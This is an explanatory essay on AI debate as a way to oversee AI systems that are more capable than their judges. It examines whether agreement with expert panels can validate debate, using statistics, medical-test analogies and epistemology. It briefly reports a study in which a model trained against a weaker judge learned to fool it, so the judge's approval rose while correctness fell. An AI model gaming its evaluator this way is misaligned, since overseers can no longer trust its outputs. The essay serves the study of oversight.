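# Can agreement with human experts validate oversight of AI that exceeds them?

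## AI debate and why expert panels are used to score it

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Several research groups have since tested it, mostly on questions whose answers the experimenters already knew. But many of the questions people would most like to ask a very capable system, such as whether a policy is fair or which research plan is wiser, have no established answer. The obvious substitute is the opinion of human experts, but it is unclear how much a good score against expert opinion proves.

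Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) considers systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. Companies train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score a model's answers and training pushes the model toward answers that score well. This works as long as the people can tell good answers from bad. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A reader who doesn't follow the science cannot tell whether the report is correct, and so cannot reward the model for getting it right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable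 Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) argues that if raters cannot distinguish true answers from false ones, training makes a model sound truthful without making it truthful.

### How a debate runs

In AI debate, two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the transcript and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information, and that debater's answer becomes the verdict. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and over many rounds of training each system learns to argue in whatever way wins. After training, the debate can be skipped, because the system should by then open with the answer it could have defended.

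Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with an argument over where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The full tree of possible points and counterpoints is far too large to show anyone, but strong debaters will each pick the line of attack most likely to succeed, so the one path they take is evidence about the rest of the tree.

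AI debate rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a competent opponent will expose a liar, and the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) states the hypothesis that best play, in which both debaters give the arguments most convincing to a human, produces true and useful answers. Irving and colleagues were clear that only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting.

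An arithmetic example shows how debate could lead a judge to better answers than the judge could reach alone. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge cannot count them, but Alice can also give the count for the lower half of the range, which determines the count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, Bob points again, and after about thirty splits they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. The judge can therefore catch the false total with some addition and one primality test.

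Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives a general model of debate. A fast algorithm *H* replaces the human judge, and its running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question *q*. On its own, *H* can settle the problems in the class P. If an AI system, Alice, may give it a supporting argument *x*, it can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. With a second round, an opponent may answer with any *y*, and Alice wins if there is some *x* that *H* accepts against every possible *y*, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Each further round extends this alternation of ∃ and ∀. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Irving and colleagues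 offer this as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms and real AI systems do not play perfectly.

Irving and Askell make a more modest case for debate with human judges. A good judge can often follow an argument they could never have come up with, checking it for consistency and against facts that are easy to look up. But judges who accept whatever flatters their prejudices will reward debaters for supplying more of it. Irving and Askell suspect that debate improves judgment above some threshold of judging ability and worsens it below that, though they call this only an intuition. They also insist that the judge must have something to check. If two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge hasn't, they can argue forever without helping the judge decide how it landed. The judge can test the number at the end of the argument about primes, but the argument about the holiday depends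 partly on whether the judge likes heat, and arguments about fairness may well depend on the judge's preferences too.

### The missing answer key

Irving and Askell recognized that it is hard to test whether debate works. People want debate for problems where there is "no other source of truth." If another source existed, developers could train an AI system on it directly and skip the debate. But without one, nobody can measure whether the debate reached the right answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about answer labels, and lists open-ended research and subjective value judgments among the tasks where developers most need methods like debate.

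Irving and Askell first proposed starting with simple questions where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not. Debate succeeds if the debater arguing for the true answer wins. The false answer has to be plausible, and the debaters have to know more than the judge, or the test is too easy. In their prototype, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog. The judge sees only the rectangles they draw on it and, at the end, a single pixel revealed by each player. The honest player won most of the informal games. Irving and Askell put little weight on this result because people are slow at making up lies, so a judge could identify the liar by asking both players to list details quickly for fifteen seconds.

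Michael and colleagues built a more realistic version around a hidden text. Their debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, had read a science-fiction story. The judge had not, and saw only the debaters' arguments and the short passages they quoted. For comparison, the researchers introduced consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time, and then decides. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the gap disappeared, with judges right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues got AI systems to debate well on similar stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no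 help.

Consultancy has become the usual baseline for debate, partly because it resembles ordinary life. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens it to a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer. But it is a low bar. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) observe in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating it only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time.

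Results are more mixed when the debaters' advantage over the judge is greater capability rather than access to hidden text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every task tested but did not reliably beat letting the judge answer directly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026), laypeople answered questions about scientific and technological developments that few of them would have heard of. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left them wrong about two times in five. Consultancy did not improve their accuracy.

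All these percentages depend on an answer key, and a 2026 study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues shows why that matters. They trained an AI model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only the model's solution, with no opposing critic, its approval kept rising through training while the share of correct solutions fell, because the model was learning to fool the judge. Adding a critic largely prevented this. The researchers could measure both effects because each problem had a reference answer that they had kept out of the debate training. On a policy question with no answer key, the same rise in approval would have looked like progress.

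### Experts in place of the key

A question about a story, such as whether a character lied to the captain, has an answer in the text, so people can settle a dispute by reading it. Even so, the official answers depend partly on human agreement, since Michael and colleagues kept only the questions on which every reader with unlimited time had picked the official answer. After the debates, the debaters still rated about one in ten official answers as fully arguable and a few as wrong.

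Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, compare solving a system of equations with deciding which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. A solution to the equations can be checked by substitution, but there is no comparable test for the policies. Two people may agree on every forecast of what each policy would do and still disagree about which is better. A choice between research plans is also hard to check, because the laboratory usually carries out only one and nobody sees how the other would have gone. Most ethical questions are "conceptual" in the sense used by Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, meaning that they have no realistically accessible true answer and no accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress on them by arguing.

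Success on stories and equations may not carry over to other subjects. Michael and colleagues warn that debate might behave differently on political and ethical issues, where judges arrive with strong opinions, because their own judges had none about the stories. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that a method may do well in their tests only because the tests use subjects with known answers.

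Some researchers have run debates on such questions and measured something other than correctness. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used moral dilemmas and contested opinions, acknowledged that they could not compute the judge's accuracy, and reported which debaters were more persuasive. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had AI models debate who was to blame in 1,000 everyday quarrels posted on Reddit. When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its opening verdict in at most 3.1% of cases, while the other two models changed theirs in 28% to 41%. These rates don't show whether GPT-4.1 was stubborn or had good judgment. Another option is to leave such questions out, as the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did when it sketched how a developer might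 use debate to argue that an AI system is safe. Its sketch covers questions about AI research and excludes any that depend on value judgments.

Scoring debate on the excluded questions requires a substitute for the answer key. Irving and Askell think such questions can still have a right answer, which is roughly what a person would conclude with no biases, all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. Since no one can consult such a person, experts serve as the practical substitute. For more realistic experiments, Irving and Askell proposed having two experts debate a question from a specialised field before a layperson, and counting as true the answer on which the debaters, or the field at large, already agreed. They called this only approximate truth, but good enough for an informative experiment. They tried it on how fast quantum computers could solve a famous class of logic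 problems, a question with no proven answer. Both debaters privately held the same view, and one argued against it. Every judge identified the "liar", meaning the debater who argued against the experts' shared view.

Cooper and colleagues do something similar with philosophical arguments. Their experts rated 951 critiques of short position texts, and an AI model scores well when its ratings resemble theirs. One text claims to derive a moral duty from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought." Three experts rated the strength of that objection at 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1, since reporting somebody's belief about a duty does not assert the duty. The AI model Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9, which Cooper and colleagues count among the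 model's largest mistakes. They are surely right here, and a reader can work out why. But the study ranks models by how far their ratings are from those of one expert, Emery Cooper, so a disagreement would count as an error even if Cooper were wrong.

Experimenters can score a debate by putting the question to a reference panel, a group of human experts whose collective answer they treat as correct, and counting how often the debate verdicts match it. Bowman and colleagues give experts a comparable role in "sandwiching" experiments, where specialists take no part until the end, when they grade what non-experts achieved with an AI model's help. It is hard to see what else an experimenter could do in practice when a question is open and may stay open.

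The objection to this procedure is that it is circular. Debate is meant to reach better answers than experts reach on their own, but any verdict that differs from the panel's lowers the score, even when the panel is wrong. A high score can therefore show that debate reproduces current expert judgment, but not that it can exceed it.

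## What agreement with a panel can and cannot show

Listing the objection's steps makes it easier to test. In the list, "agreement score" means the share of a debate's verdicts that match the panel's answers.

1. On questions with no answer key, an experimenter's only evidence about a debate's accuracy is its agreement score.
2. A debate is more accurate than the panel only if it reaches the right answer on some questions that the panel gets wrong.
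3. Every such answer differs from the panel's, and so lowers the agreement score.
4. Therefore an agreement score can never show that a debate is more accurate than the panel.

It is hard to dispute that a debate can beat the panel only where the panel is wrong, or that the debate loses a point each time it does so. The "only" in the first premise and the "never" in the conclusion are doubtful, because an experimenter may know something about the panel besides its answers. If the experimenter knew that the panel was wrong about one question in seven, a debate that disagreed with it on one question in seven might look rather good. Arithmetic on yes/no questions shows how much the experimenter would need to know.

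The argument also assumes, as Irving and Askell do, that even questions of value can have right answers. Anyone who hopes debate will exceed expert judgment on such questions has to assume this too, since otherwise the experts could not be wrong.

### Why a copy outscores a perfect debate

Suppose a panel answers 100 yes/no questions about whether policies would achieve their aims, and 85 of its answers are right. Let *q* be the panel's accuracy, here 85%, *a* the debate's accuracy, and *A* the agreement score. The experimenter can measure *A* directly, but cannot observe *a* and usually does not know *q*.

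Suppose a panel answers 85 of 100 questions correctly. A debate whose judge thinks so much like the panel that the verdicts always match would have an agreement score of 100%, but it would be only 85% accurate because it would repeat the panel's 15 mistakes. A debate that always reached the truth would differ from the panel on those 15 questions, so its agreement score would be 85%. Ranking the two by agreement would place the first debate 15 points ahead, even though it is 15 points less accurate.

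A debate can also be as accurate as the panel and still have a low agreement score. Suppose both are right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent. They are then both right on about 72% of questions (0.85 × 0.85) and both wrong on about 2% (0.15 × 0.15), which gives an agreement score of 74.5%. A debate that copies the panel's answers has the same accuracy but scores 100%. The score therefore depends heavily on which questions a debate gets wrong, as well as on how many.

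A developer can copy the panel unintentionally by trying many versions of a debate protocol and keeping the one with the highest agreement score. This selects for verdicts that match the panel's, including its mistakes. While the protocol is poor, such selection probably does more good than harm, because the panel is usually right. But if the panel answers 85 of 100 questions correctly, the debate can score above 85% only by repeating some of the panel's errors. To score 95%, it must repeat at least ten of the panel's fifteen mistakes.

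### The range of accuracy a score allows

If the experimenter knows *A* and *q* but nothing else, the debate's accuracy must lie within a certain range. Let *x* be the share of all questions on which the debate is right and the panel is wrong. Debate and panel disagree on 1 − *A* of the questions, and on a yes/no question one of them must be right, so the panel alone is right on 1 − *A* − *x*. Starting from the panel's accuracy, the debate gains *x* and loses 1 − *A* − *x*:

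*a* = *q* + *x* − (1 − *A* − *x*) = *A* + *q* − 1 + 2*x*

Accuracy is lowest when *x* is zero, meaning the panel is right in every disagreement. It is then *A* + *q* − 1, provided *A* and *q* add up to at least 1, as they will for any panel and debate worth testing. Accuracy is highest when *x* is as large as possible. *x* cannot exceed the share of disagreements, 1 − *A*, or the share of questions the panel gets wrong, 1 − *q*. Putting the smaller of these into the equation gives 1 − |*A* − *q*|, where |*A* − *q*| is the size of the difference between *A* and *q*.

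If a debate agrees with the panel on 80 of 100 questions and the panel is right on 85, the debate's accuracy can be anywhere from 65% to 95%. It is 65% if the debate is wrong in all 20 disagreements and shares all 15 of the panel's mistakes. It is 95% if the debate corrects all 15 mistakes and makes five of its own. An experimenter who sees only the agreement score cannot tell whether the debate is far worse than the panel or far better.

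By the same equation, the debate's accuracy exceeds the panel's accuracy *q* exactly when 2*x* is greater than 1 − *A*, meaning the debate is right in more than half of the disagreements. In the example, it needs at least eleven of the twenty. (If the questions had three or more possible answers, both sides could be wrong in a disagreement, and the debate would need to be right in more of them than the panel.) The agreement score treats all of these disagreements as errors, although they are the only cases that determine which of the two is more accurate.

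The lower end of the range, *A* + *q* − 1, can never be higher than *q*, because *A* can never be higher than 100%. So even an experimenter who knows the panel's accuracy exactly cannot prove from the agreement score that the debate is more accurate than the panel, unless they also know something about how the errors overlap. A low score can prove that the debate is less accurate. If *q* is 85%, a debate that scores 60% has an accuracy of at most 75%.

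High agreement with an accurate panel shows that a debate is accurate too. If the panel is right 95% of the time and the debate agrees with it 95% of the time, the debate is right at least 90% of the time. That would be valuable to someone who wants answers nearly as good as an expert's for less money. But the debate's accuracy can exceed the panel's by no more than 1 − *A*, the rate at which they disagree, so a debate that agrees with the panel 97% of the time can improve on it by at most three percentage points.

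Medical regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, because they usually have to judge a new diagnostic test against an older one that also makes mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that agreement does not mean correctness. A new test will agree poorly with the comparison method whether it is better or worse, and there is "no statistical solution" for telling which is the case. The FDA therefore tells manufacturers to report "agreement" rather than accuracy when the comparison method is fallible.

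The guidance includes a worked example of 220 patients, in which a new test and an old one agree on 211, or 95.9%. A definitive test shows that both were wrong about seven of those 211 patients, and that the new test was right in eight of the nine disagreements. The new test is right for 96.4% of all patients and the old one for 93.2%. If the old test had been right in eight of the nine disagreements instead, agreement would still have been 95.9%, so the FDA could not have used that figure to decide which test to prefer.

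### Where "never" is too strong

An experimenter who knows how the errors overlap can do better. Suppose that the debate is just as likely to be wrong on questions the panel gets right as on questions it gets wrong. The errors are then independent, and debate and panel agree when both are right, with probability *aq*, or when both are wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*). So

*A* = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

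and solving for the debate's accuracy gives

*a* = (*A* + *q* − 1) / (2*q* − 1)

With an agreement score of 80% and a panel accuracy of 85%, the debate's accuracy is 0.65 / 0.70, or about 93%, which is clearly better than the panel's. The score understates the debate's accuracy by thirteen points because the debate is right in about fourteen of the twenty disagreements per 100 questions. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) derives a similar result for medical tests. When errors are independent, a reference that gives some false alarms makes a useful new test appear to miss more cases than it does.

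So the objection's conclusion is false as stated. An agreement score can show that debate outperforms the panel if the experimenter also knows *q* and knows that the errors are independent. Under those conditions, a higher score also means a better debate, because the debate can't be copying the panel if their errors are independent. The table shows what different scores imply when the panel is right 85% of the time.

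| Agreement score | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy | Accuracy if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 55% | 85% | 79% |
| 75% | 60% | 90% | 86% |
| 80% | 65% | 95% | 93% |
| 85% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 75% | 95% | impossible |
| 100% | 85% | 85% | impossible |

The last two rows are impossible under independence because the score exceeds the panel's accuracy, which can happen only when debate and panel share mistakes. An experimenter who knows *q* can therefore sometimes rule out independence. But a score of 80% is compatible with both independence and heavy overlap, and is not evidence for one over the other.

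The estimate is also sensitive to *q*, the panel's assumed accuracy. If the agreement score stays at 80% but the panel is right 90% of the time instead of 85%, the formula gives the debate an accuracy of 87.5%, which is worse than the panel's. If the panel is right only 80% of the time, the formula gives the debate an accuracy of 100%. An error of five points in *q* can therefore reverse the result, and probably nobody knows a panel's accuracy on open policy questions to within five points.

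Independence is even harder to defend. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) examines rapid COVID-19 tests, which manufacturers had to compare with a laboratory test called PCR. PCR almost always detects any virus on the swab, so when it misses an infection, the swab probably picked up no virus. A rapid test on a second swab from the same place will probably miss the infection too, so the two tests' errors are not independent.

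Obradović uses "tendency to wrongly agree" for cases where the new test is more likely than not to be wrong when the reference is wrong. In one example, the reference is right 90% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and the new test agrees with it 90% of the time. Without any assumption about the errors, the new test's accuracy is between 80% and 100%. If the tests tend to wrongly agree, its accuracy is between 80% and 90%, so it can't be more accurate than the reference.

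The same assumption lowers the estimate more in the debate example. If the debate corrects at most half of the panel's fifteen mistakes, its accuracy is at most 80%, which is lower than the panel's. With independent errors, it was 93%. The two figures use the same agreement score and panel accuracy, and differ only in the assumption about shared error. There are good reasons to expect shared error in debates. The AI systems learned much of what they know from text that experts wrote, and the judge may have read the same textbooks as the panel.

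Obradović shows how far an imperfect reference can mislead, using the example of BinaxNOW, a widely used rapid test. In the final results of the study behind its emergency approval, BinaxNOW missed 15.4% of the infections that PCR had found. If PCR finds 90% of infections and raises no false alarms, BinaxNOW missed between 20% and 23.9% of all infections. Obradović could calculate this range only because other research had estimated how often PCR fails.

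An experimenter who wants to use the formula for debate also needs outside evidence about *q* and about shared error. Neither the panel's opinion of its own accuracy nor the agreement score can provide it. The evidence could come from questions whose answers later became known, or from a third source of answers whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the other two.

### When the experts disagree with one another

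So far we have assumed that the panel has a single answer to each question. In practice that answer is often a majority vote, and on questions of value or strategy the vote may be close. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that close votes make the score much less informative. If three experts out of five say yes, another expert with the same training has about a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority, and a coin toss has a 50% chance, so a good expert will score only slightly higher than a coin toss on such questions.

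Elangovan and colleagues compared three radiologists and several AI models with the majority view of five other radiologists on 500 chest X-rays. The three radiologists matched the majority about 95% of the time when the five agreed, but 63% of the time when the five split three to two.

The effect on comparisons with AI was large. For one task, spotting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, Elangovan and colleagues used an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a reader misses devices or raises false alarms. On the unanimous cases, the radiologists scored 0.98, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 each scored more than 0.22 lower. On the split cases, the radiologists fell to 0.72, while the four models tested averaged 0.76. Anyone who looked only at the split cases would have concluded that the models had overtaken the radiologists, but the reference labels for those cases were too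 noisy to show that the radiologists were still better at finding devices.

Elangovan and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement among the experts, and experimenters could easily do this for debate. It deals with noise but not with shared error, because a unanimous panel can still be wrong.

Agreement with an average rating can also mislead. *SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores AI judges of scientific figures against the mean of several human ratings, and reports how often human raters agree with each other as the "rater ceiling." An AI model could pass that ceiling without seeing anything in the figures that people miss. An average of several ratings is less erratic than a single rating, so a model that predicts the average well can be closer to it than individual raters are to each other. Deng and colleagues caution that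 the two scores measure different things.

### Asking experts which answer is better

Experimenters can show a panel of experts two pieces of work, one by an AI system and one by a professional, without saying which is which, and ask which is better. The panel then compares the two instead of supplying an answer key, and the professional's work isn't treated as the standard. The AI system is not penalized for departing from that work, provided the experts think the departure is an improvement.

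Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used this method in *GDPval* to compare AI systems with professionals in 44 occupations, including accountants, lawyers and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, and each task took an expert an average of seven hours to complete. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the unlabelled results, spending more than an hour on each comparison. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

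Later models have done much better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. By November 2026 OpenAI was reporting results on GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval with longer assignments in fields such as consulting and finance. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this version than the model it replaced.

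Patwardhan and colleagues say that their measure has no upper limit, since they can replace the professionals' work with that of increasingly strong AI models as the basis for comparison. This is an advantage over an agreement score, because an AI system that surpassed the professionals could win, while a perfect imitator would only tie. But the headline figures combine wins with ties, so a perfect imitator would score 100%. A result of 84.9% could come from a system that usually wins or from one that usually ties. To show that a system exceeds the professionals, one needs to count its wins separately and find that they outnumber its losses.

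The method still depends on what experts can recognize, which is often much more than they can produce. An accountant who has overlooked a tax rule may see that a rival memo is right to apply it, just as the judge in Irving and Askell's account of debate can follow an argument they would never have thought of. In such cases, a panel can certify work better than its own. But suppose one of two strategy papers warns that a supplier will go bankrupt, for reasons that most people in the industry find weak. If the warning is correct, the panel will prefer the worse paper because its members don't recognize the risk.

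It is not obvious how much easier it is to recognize good work than to produce it. The gap is very large for mathematical proofs, which can take years to find and minutes to check. It may be quite small for long-range strategy, because a good strategy depends largely on anticipating events correctly, and a reader can't check that by reading more carefully.

Experts may also reward things that have little to do with quality. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that GDPval results vary greatly by file format. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 14% of the time on plain text and 48% on slide presentations. Attractive formatting could explain part of the gap, although Patwardhan and colleagues note that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and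 Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so many of their choices were either close or idiosyncratic.

Expert comparison is expensive, and researchers have started using AI models to do it. *GDPval* came with an experimental automated grader, which agreed with the human experts 66% of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as its judge and reports that the model reached the same result as human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons. The argument for trusting these graders is that they agree with experts, so the arithmetic above applies to them too. A grader that noticed strengths the experts had overlooked would agree with them less often and therefore look worse.

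Experimenters could adapt blind preference to debate. They could show experts the panel's original answer and the debate's verdict, unlabeled and with the reasons for each, and ask which is better supported. If the experts chose the verdict over the panel's answer, the disagreement would count in the debate's favor, whereas an agreement score would have counted it as an error. This seems clearly better than counting matches. But it also makes the experts judges of another debate, and a persuasive falsehood could convince them, as a lone AI model's wrong solutions convinced the judge in the training experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues. The method assumes that people who read both sides tend to choose the truth, which is much of what the experiments were supposed to test.

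### Whether the procedure is really circular

The arithmetic shows a shortage of evidence, which is a different fault from the circularity that critics of panel scoring allege. The philosopher Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, distinguishes two kinds of circular argument. A logically circular argument has its conclusion among its premises, as in "Debate is reliable, therefore debate is reliable," which is valid but useless. In an epistemically circular argument, the conclusion is not among the premises, but nobody could accept them without already relying on the conclusion.

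Alston's main example is sense perception. Suppose someone tries to show that perception is reliable by collecting cases in which it was right, such as a person correctly believing there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. The obvious way to confirm that belief is to look out of the window, which relies on perception. So does asking a friend to look, or checking a photograph. The argument doesn't include the reliability of perception as a premise, but every case in it depends on perception. Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from that source. He thinks perception, memory and reasoning are plausible examples.

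Testing debate against a panel is not circular in either sense, because the evidence comes from the experts and the conclusion is about debate. The argument is that the panel is mostly right and debate mostly agrees with it, so debate is mostly right. The argument is respectable, and the lower limit of *A* + *q* − 1 measures exactly how strong it is, but it cannot establish that debate is better than the panel.

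The case for trusting the panel is circular if it rests on the panel's members, or experts like them, considering the panel reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes a similar case from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne wants to know whether her car's fuel gauge works. She reads "full" on the gauge, concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After many repetitions the gauge has a perfect record, but it would have the same record if it were broken. A panel scored against its own answers also gets 100%, whether its true accuracy is 85% or 50%.

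The comparison would also be circular if panel members consulted the AI systems under test before answering, as busy experts might well do. The FDA warns manufacturers against comparing a new test with any procedure that uses the new test's own results, because this biases the comparison in the new test's favour. For *A* to mean anything, experimenters have to keep the panel's answers independent of the debate.

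Philosophers disagree about how bad epistemic circularity is. Alston argues that it does not always ruin an argument. If a person can be justified in believing that there is a goldfinch outside without first proving that perception is reliable, then a list of such beliefs can justify the conclusion that perception is reliable. He accepts that the argument could never persuade someone who doubted their senses. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later added that a crystal-ball gazer can use the same defence, saying that if the ball is reliable, its record will show it. Vogel and Richard Fumerton think that no theory of knowledge should let people learn in this way that a source is reliable. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that Alston's tolerance of circularity has worse consequences than he realized.

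The dispute matters less for panels than it might seem, because someone deciding whether to rely on debate beyond expert level really is unsure whether the experts are right on the disputed questions. Even on Alston's generous view, the experts' own word can't remove that doubt.

It matters more whether expert judgment is a basic source. If it were, the only way to check a panel would be to consult more experts, and the objection would be as hard to escape as doubts about perception. This may be true for purely moral questions, since it is difficult to see how anyone could check a moral judgment without making another one, but most factual questions can be checked in other ways. Obradović describes the same threat of regress in medicine, where checking one reference test seems to require a second, and checking the second requires a third. Doctors avoid the regress by using autopsies, biopsies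 and patients' responses to treatment. Experts on policy and strategy also make claims that can be checked against events without consulting experts, and their record on those claims is the natural basis for estimating *q*.

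## How accurate expert panels are

An agreement score means little without an estimate of how often the panel is right. The panel's accuracy depends partly on how good the individual experts are and partly on how their answers are combined. The effect of combining answers is easier to calculate, at least in simple cases.

### How a panel reaches one answer

Most panels take a majority vote. When there are only two experts, a third often settles disagreements, as in a set of about 200,000 breast-cancer screenings that Elangovan and colleagues analyzed. They treat the third expert's decision as one more opinion, since another expert might have decided differently.

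A confidence-weighted vote gives some members more influence than others. If members err independently, the best weight for a member who is right with probability *p* on yes/no questions is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). This is 2.20 for a member who is right 90% of the time and 0.85 for one who is right 70% of the time, so the stronger member should outvote two of the weaker ones but not three.

The trouble is that panels usually know how confident their members are, and not how accurate. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has scored political experts' forecasts since the 1980s, described the difference in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. When experts were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time. A panel that took such an expert at their word would let one vote override two equally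 good ones. (The "surprisingly popular" method tries to avoid this by asking members to predict the vote and favoring the answer that does better than they predicted.)

In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds. After each round, an organizer circulates a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts may revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the summary can alert experts to something they overlooked. But experts may also move toward the middle just to match the others. The final round will then show more agreement than the evidence supports, so experimenters should keep the first-round answers too.

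### What extra members add

The Condorcet jury theorem, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician, explains why a panel can be more accurate than its members. If each member is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right more often than any one member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. Suppose five experts are each right 70% of the time on yes/no questions. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right, which has a probability of

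10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

By the same arithmetic, if panel members are usually wrong, their majority vote is less accurate than a single member. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority of a panel of five is right about 41% of the time, and that of a larger panel is right even less often.

A panel's accuracy depends heavily on whether its members' errors are independent. Suppose the experts who are right 70% of the time all learned from a textbook whose errors cause them to get the same 20 of every 100 questions wrong. To be right on 70 questions overall, each must get 70 of the other 80 right, or 87.5%. The table compares this panel with panels whose errors are independent.

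| Panel size | Members 70% accurate, independent errors | Members 45% accurate, independent errors | Members 70% accurate, 20 shared mistakes per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 45% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 41% | 79% |
| 25 | 98% | 31% | 80% |

Increasing a panel from five members to 25 raises its accuracy by about fifteen percentage points when the members' errors are independent, but by only about one point when the members share a textbook. The accuracy of the panel with the shared textbook can't exceed 80%, however many members it has. If the members shared all their mistakes, the panel would be no more accurate than one member.

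The shared textbook also makes unanimity misleading. All five experts agree on about 61 of the 100 questions, including the 20 they all get wrong, so their unanimous answers are right only 67% of the time. When they split, the majority is right 97% of the time. If their errors were independent, unanimous answers would be right 99% of the time, and the majority in a split vote 81%. Real panels are less clear-cut than this example, and unanimity is probably a good sign more often than not. But an experimenter who drops every disputed question to get a cleaner answer key may end up with a higher proportion of shared mistakes.

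Sometimes most experts in a field make the same mistake. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, give the example of the luminiferous aether, an invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travels through. A panel of physicists in 1880 would presumably have endorsed it, and so would a panel ten times the size. Physicists gave it up only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think physics corrects its mistakes better than psychology does because hypotheses in physics are easier to test.

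Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they base their answers on different information. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock imagines several advisers who each put the probability of something at 70%. If they relied on different data, with one using code-breaking, for example, the combined probability should be higher than 70%. Starting from even odds, agreement among five advisers would justify about 99% if their evidence were entirely separate, but only 70% if they had all read the same report. Anyone assembling a panel should therefore ask what each member's answer is based on, and may gain more from one expert with different sources than from ten with the same ones.

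### How researchers measure agreement

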